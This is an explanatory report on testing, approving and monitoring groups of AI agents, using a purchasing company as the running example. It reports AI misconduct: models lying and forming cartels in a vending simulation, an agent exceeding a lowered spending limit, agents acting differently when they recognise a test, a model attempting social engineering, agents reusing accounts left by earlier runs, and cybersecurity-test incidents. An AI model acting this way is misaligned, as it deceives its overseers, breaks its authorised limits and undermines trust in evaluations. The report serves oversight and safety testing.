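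Experimental evidence supports testing agents in combination. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3% of the time using either model alone.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing agents from several organisations together in a shared sandbox. If the sellers refuse, the company can simulate a range of plausible sellers, including copies of its own agent. Simulation gives weaker evidence because the company has to guess how the real sellers' agents work.

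The 2026 report also describes a hypothetical purchasing failure that would make a good test case. A company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't simply undo the deal, because the seller has already accepted it. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents confirm their authority just before they commit, and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period.

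### When approval should expire

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how much confidence they justify in AI agents for military command. They divide the case for using a system into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the purchasing agents, the claim might be "they stay within budget" and the evidence might be the 75 clean runs. The argument must include a reason to expect that real sellers will behave enough like the simulated ones. Agents can also change after the company has approved them.

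Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weakest part of the case for AI agents. One reason is that an agent's memories can change its behaviour without a software update, so requiring new tests only after an update would miss the change.

They recommend measuring normal variation before release by running the same task repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory. Suppose the purchasing company gives the same 50 requests to 20 fresh copies of the group, and each copy asks for a second quote on between 44 and 49 requests. If the agents later ask for second quotes on only 35, that is outside the normal range.

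To help find the cause, the company can keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly give it a sample of the live agents' requests. If the frozen copy asks for a second quote 46 times while the live agents do so 35 times, the live agents' memories are a likely cause. If both ask 35 times, the requests may have changed, or an outside provider may have updated the model behind both the live agents and the frozen copy.

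The comparison is limited when the frozen copy asks a seller a question that the live agents never asked, because there is no recorded answer to replay. It also won't reveal a fault that both copies share.

Richard and colleagues also recommend that approval have an expiry condition and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. The decision should be reopened if the group's membership changes or its behaviour changes greatly, but they acknowledge that nobody has established how large the change in behaviour must be. Many of the methods they discuss come from preprints, and researchers have not validated them under military conditions.

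For the purchasing company, a reasonable set of triggers would be:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or further training | All parts of the test, including long runs |
| New prompt or memory rules | Broad coverage and partner changes, plus long runs if the memory rules changed |
| New tool or permission | Tasks that use it, faults in the tool, and a sample of ordinary weeks |
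| More or fewer agents | The whole group at the new size, including shortages of money and stock |
| New sellers, or new agents at old sellers | Runs with those sellers, including late replies and unusual offers |
| Unexplained change in behaviour | Comparison with the frozen copy, with closer supervision until the company finds the cause |

In their 2025 guidance, Reid and colleagues treat an agent with a reworded prompt or an extra tool as effectively a different agent. They also recommend rechecking language-model judges against people after any meaningful change to the system. Repeating the entire test after every small edit would be impractical, so a developer can start by rerunning 100 saved configurations. If an edit has raised the failure rate to 5%, there is a 99% chance that at least one run fails. If the new rate is only 1%, the chance is 63%, so a clean result does not rule out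 a small increase.

According to Anderson, Claude stopped lying and forming cartels in Vending-Bench Arena when Anthropic removed some business training and training to resist hostile agents from Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 still formed cartels in some of Andon Labs' own simulations, so the improvement may depend on the setting. A company that relies on it should repeat the test in its own market.

### Monitoring after release

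The purchasing company should monitor total spending, attempted duplicate orders, second quotes and prices compared with an outside index. It should also track the size of the shared notes and the number of messages per order, because these can reveal changes that no failure rule covers. These early signs are not reliable enough to replace a hard spending limit. The company also needs to notice when a familiar seller starts to negotiate differently, since the seller may have replaced its agent without telling anyone.

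Human approval works only if people have time for it. If each of the five agents proposes 40 orders a day and each order takes two minutes, one person needs 6 hours and 40 minutes a day to check them all. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and secretly adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors would probably miss about 40% of similar real ones. Reviewers also need the authority to stop the agents, not just to report a problem.

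Even careful searches of the logs can miss failures. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later discovered that its automated search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A company that reports "no incidents" should therefore state which logs it searched and how.

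### What developers and governments report now

Developers' published tests cannot yet replace a company's own. The agent coordination tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 measure capability, and the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes agent-safety tests in a coding tool and in computer-use settings. The purchasing company could not learn from either kind of test how five copies share a budget or respond to the same discount.

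A more recent card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, shows why readers should ask whether the agents recognised the test. Anthropic's investigators judged that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results.

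Government institutes have begun to publish guidance on groups of agents. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues and released it as the first publication of the country's AI Safety Institute. The UK AI Security Institute has published tests of individual models, including *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether each of four models would sabotage safety research when acting as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory.

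The UK institute has also found interactions between agents that it did not set out to test. ITPro's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack* reports that later agents in a security assessment discovered and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. Those runs were not independent, so the 3/N rule would not apply. According to Information Security Buzz, the institute is introducing continuous monitoring of agents during tests and improving its sandboxes.

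Incidents can also change a developer's judgement of risk. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### Questions to ask about a test report

If a report doesn't answer one of these questions, the reader can ask the testers or limit the release to conditions that the test clearly covered.

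- What counted as a failure, and who looked for problems outside that definition?
- Which model, prompts, tools and number of agents did the testers use, and what has changed since?
- How did they choose the configurations, and how many runs did each one get?
- Could memories, files or accounts carry over from one run to the next?
- Which partners did the agents meet, and had they trained or worked with them before?
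- How long was the longest run compared with the planned use, and was anything still changing at the end?
- Where the testers saw no failures, how high could the failure rate still be?
- Did the agents recognise the test, and did that change what they did?
- What did the simulation leave out, and has anyone compared it with real use?
- When does the approval expire, what would end it sooner, and who can stop the agents?
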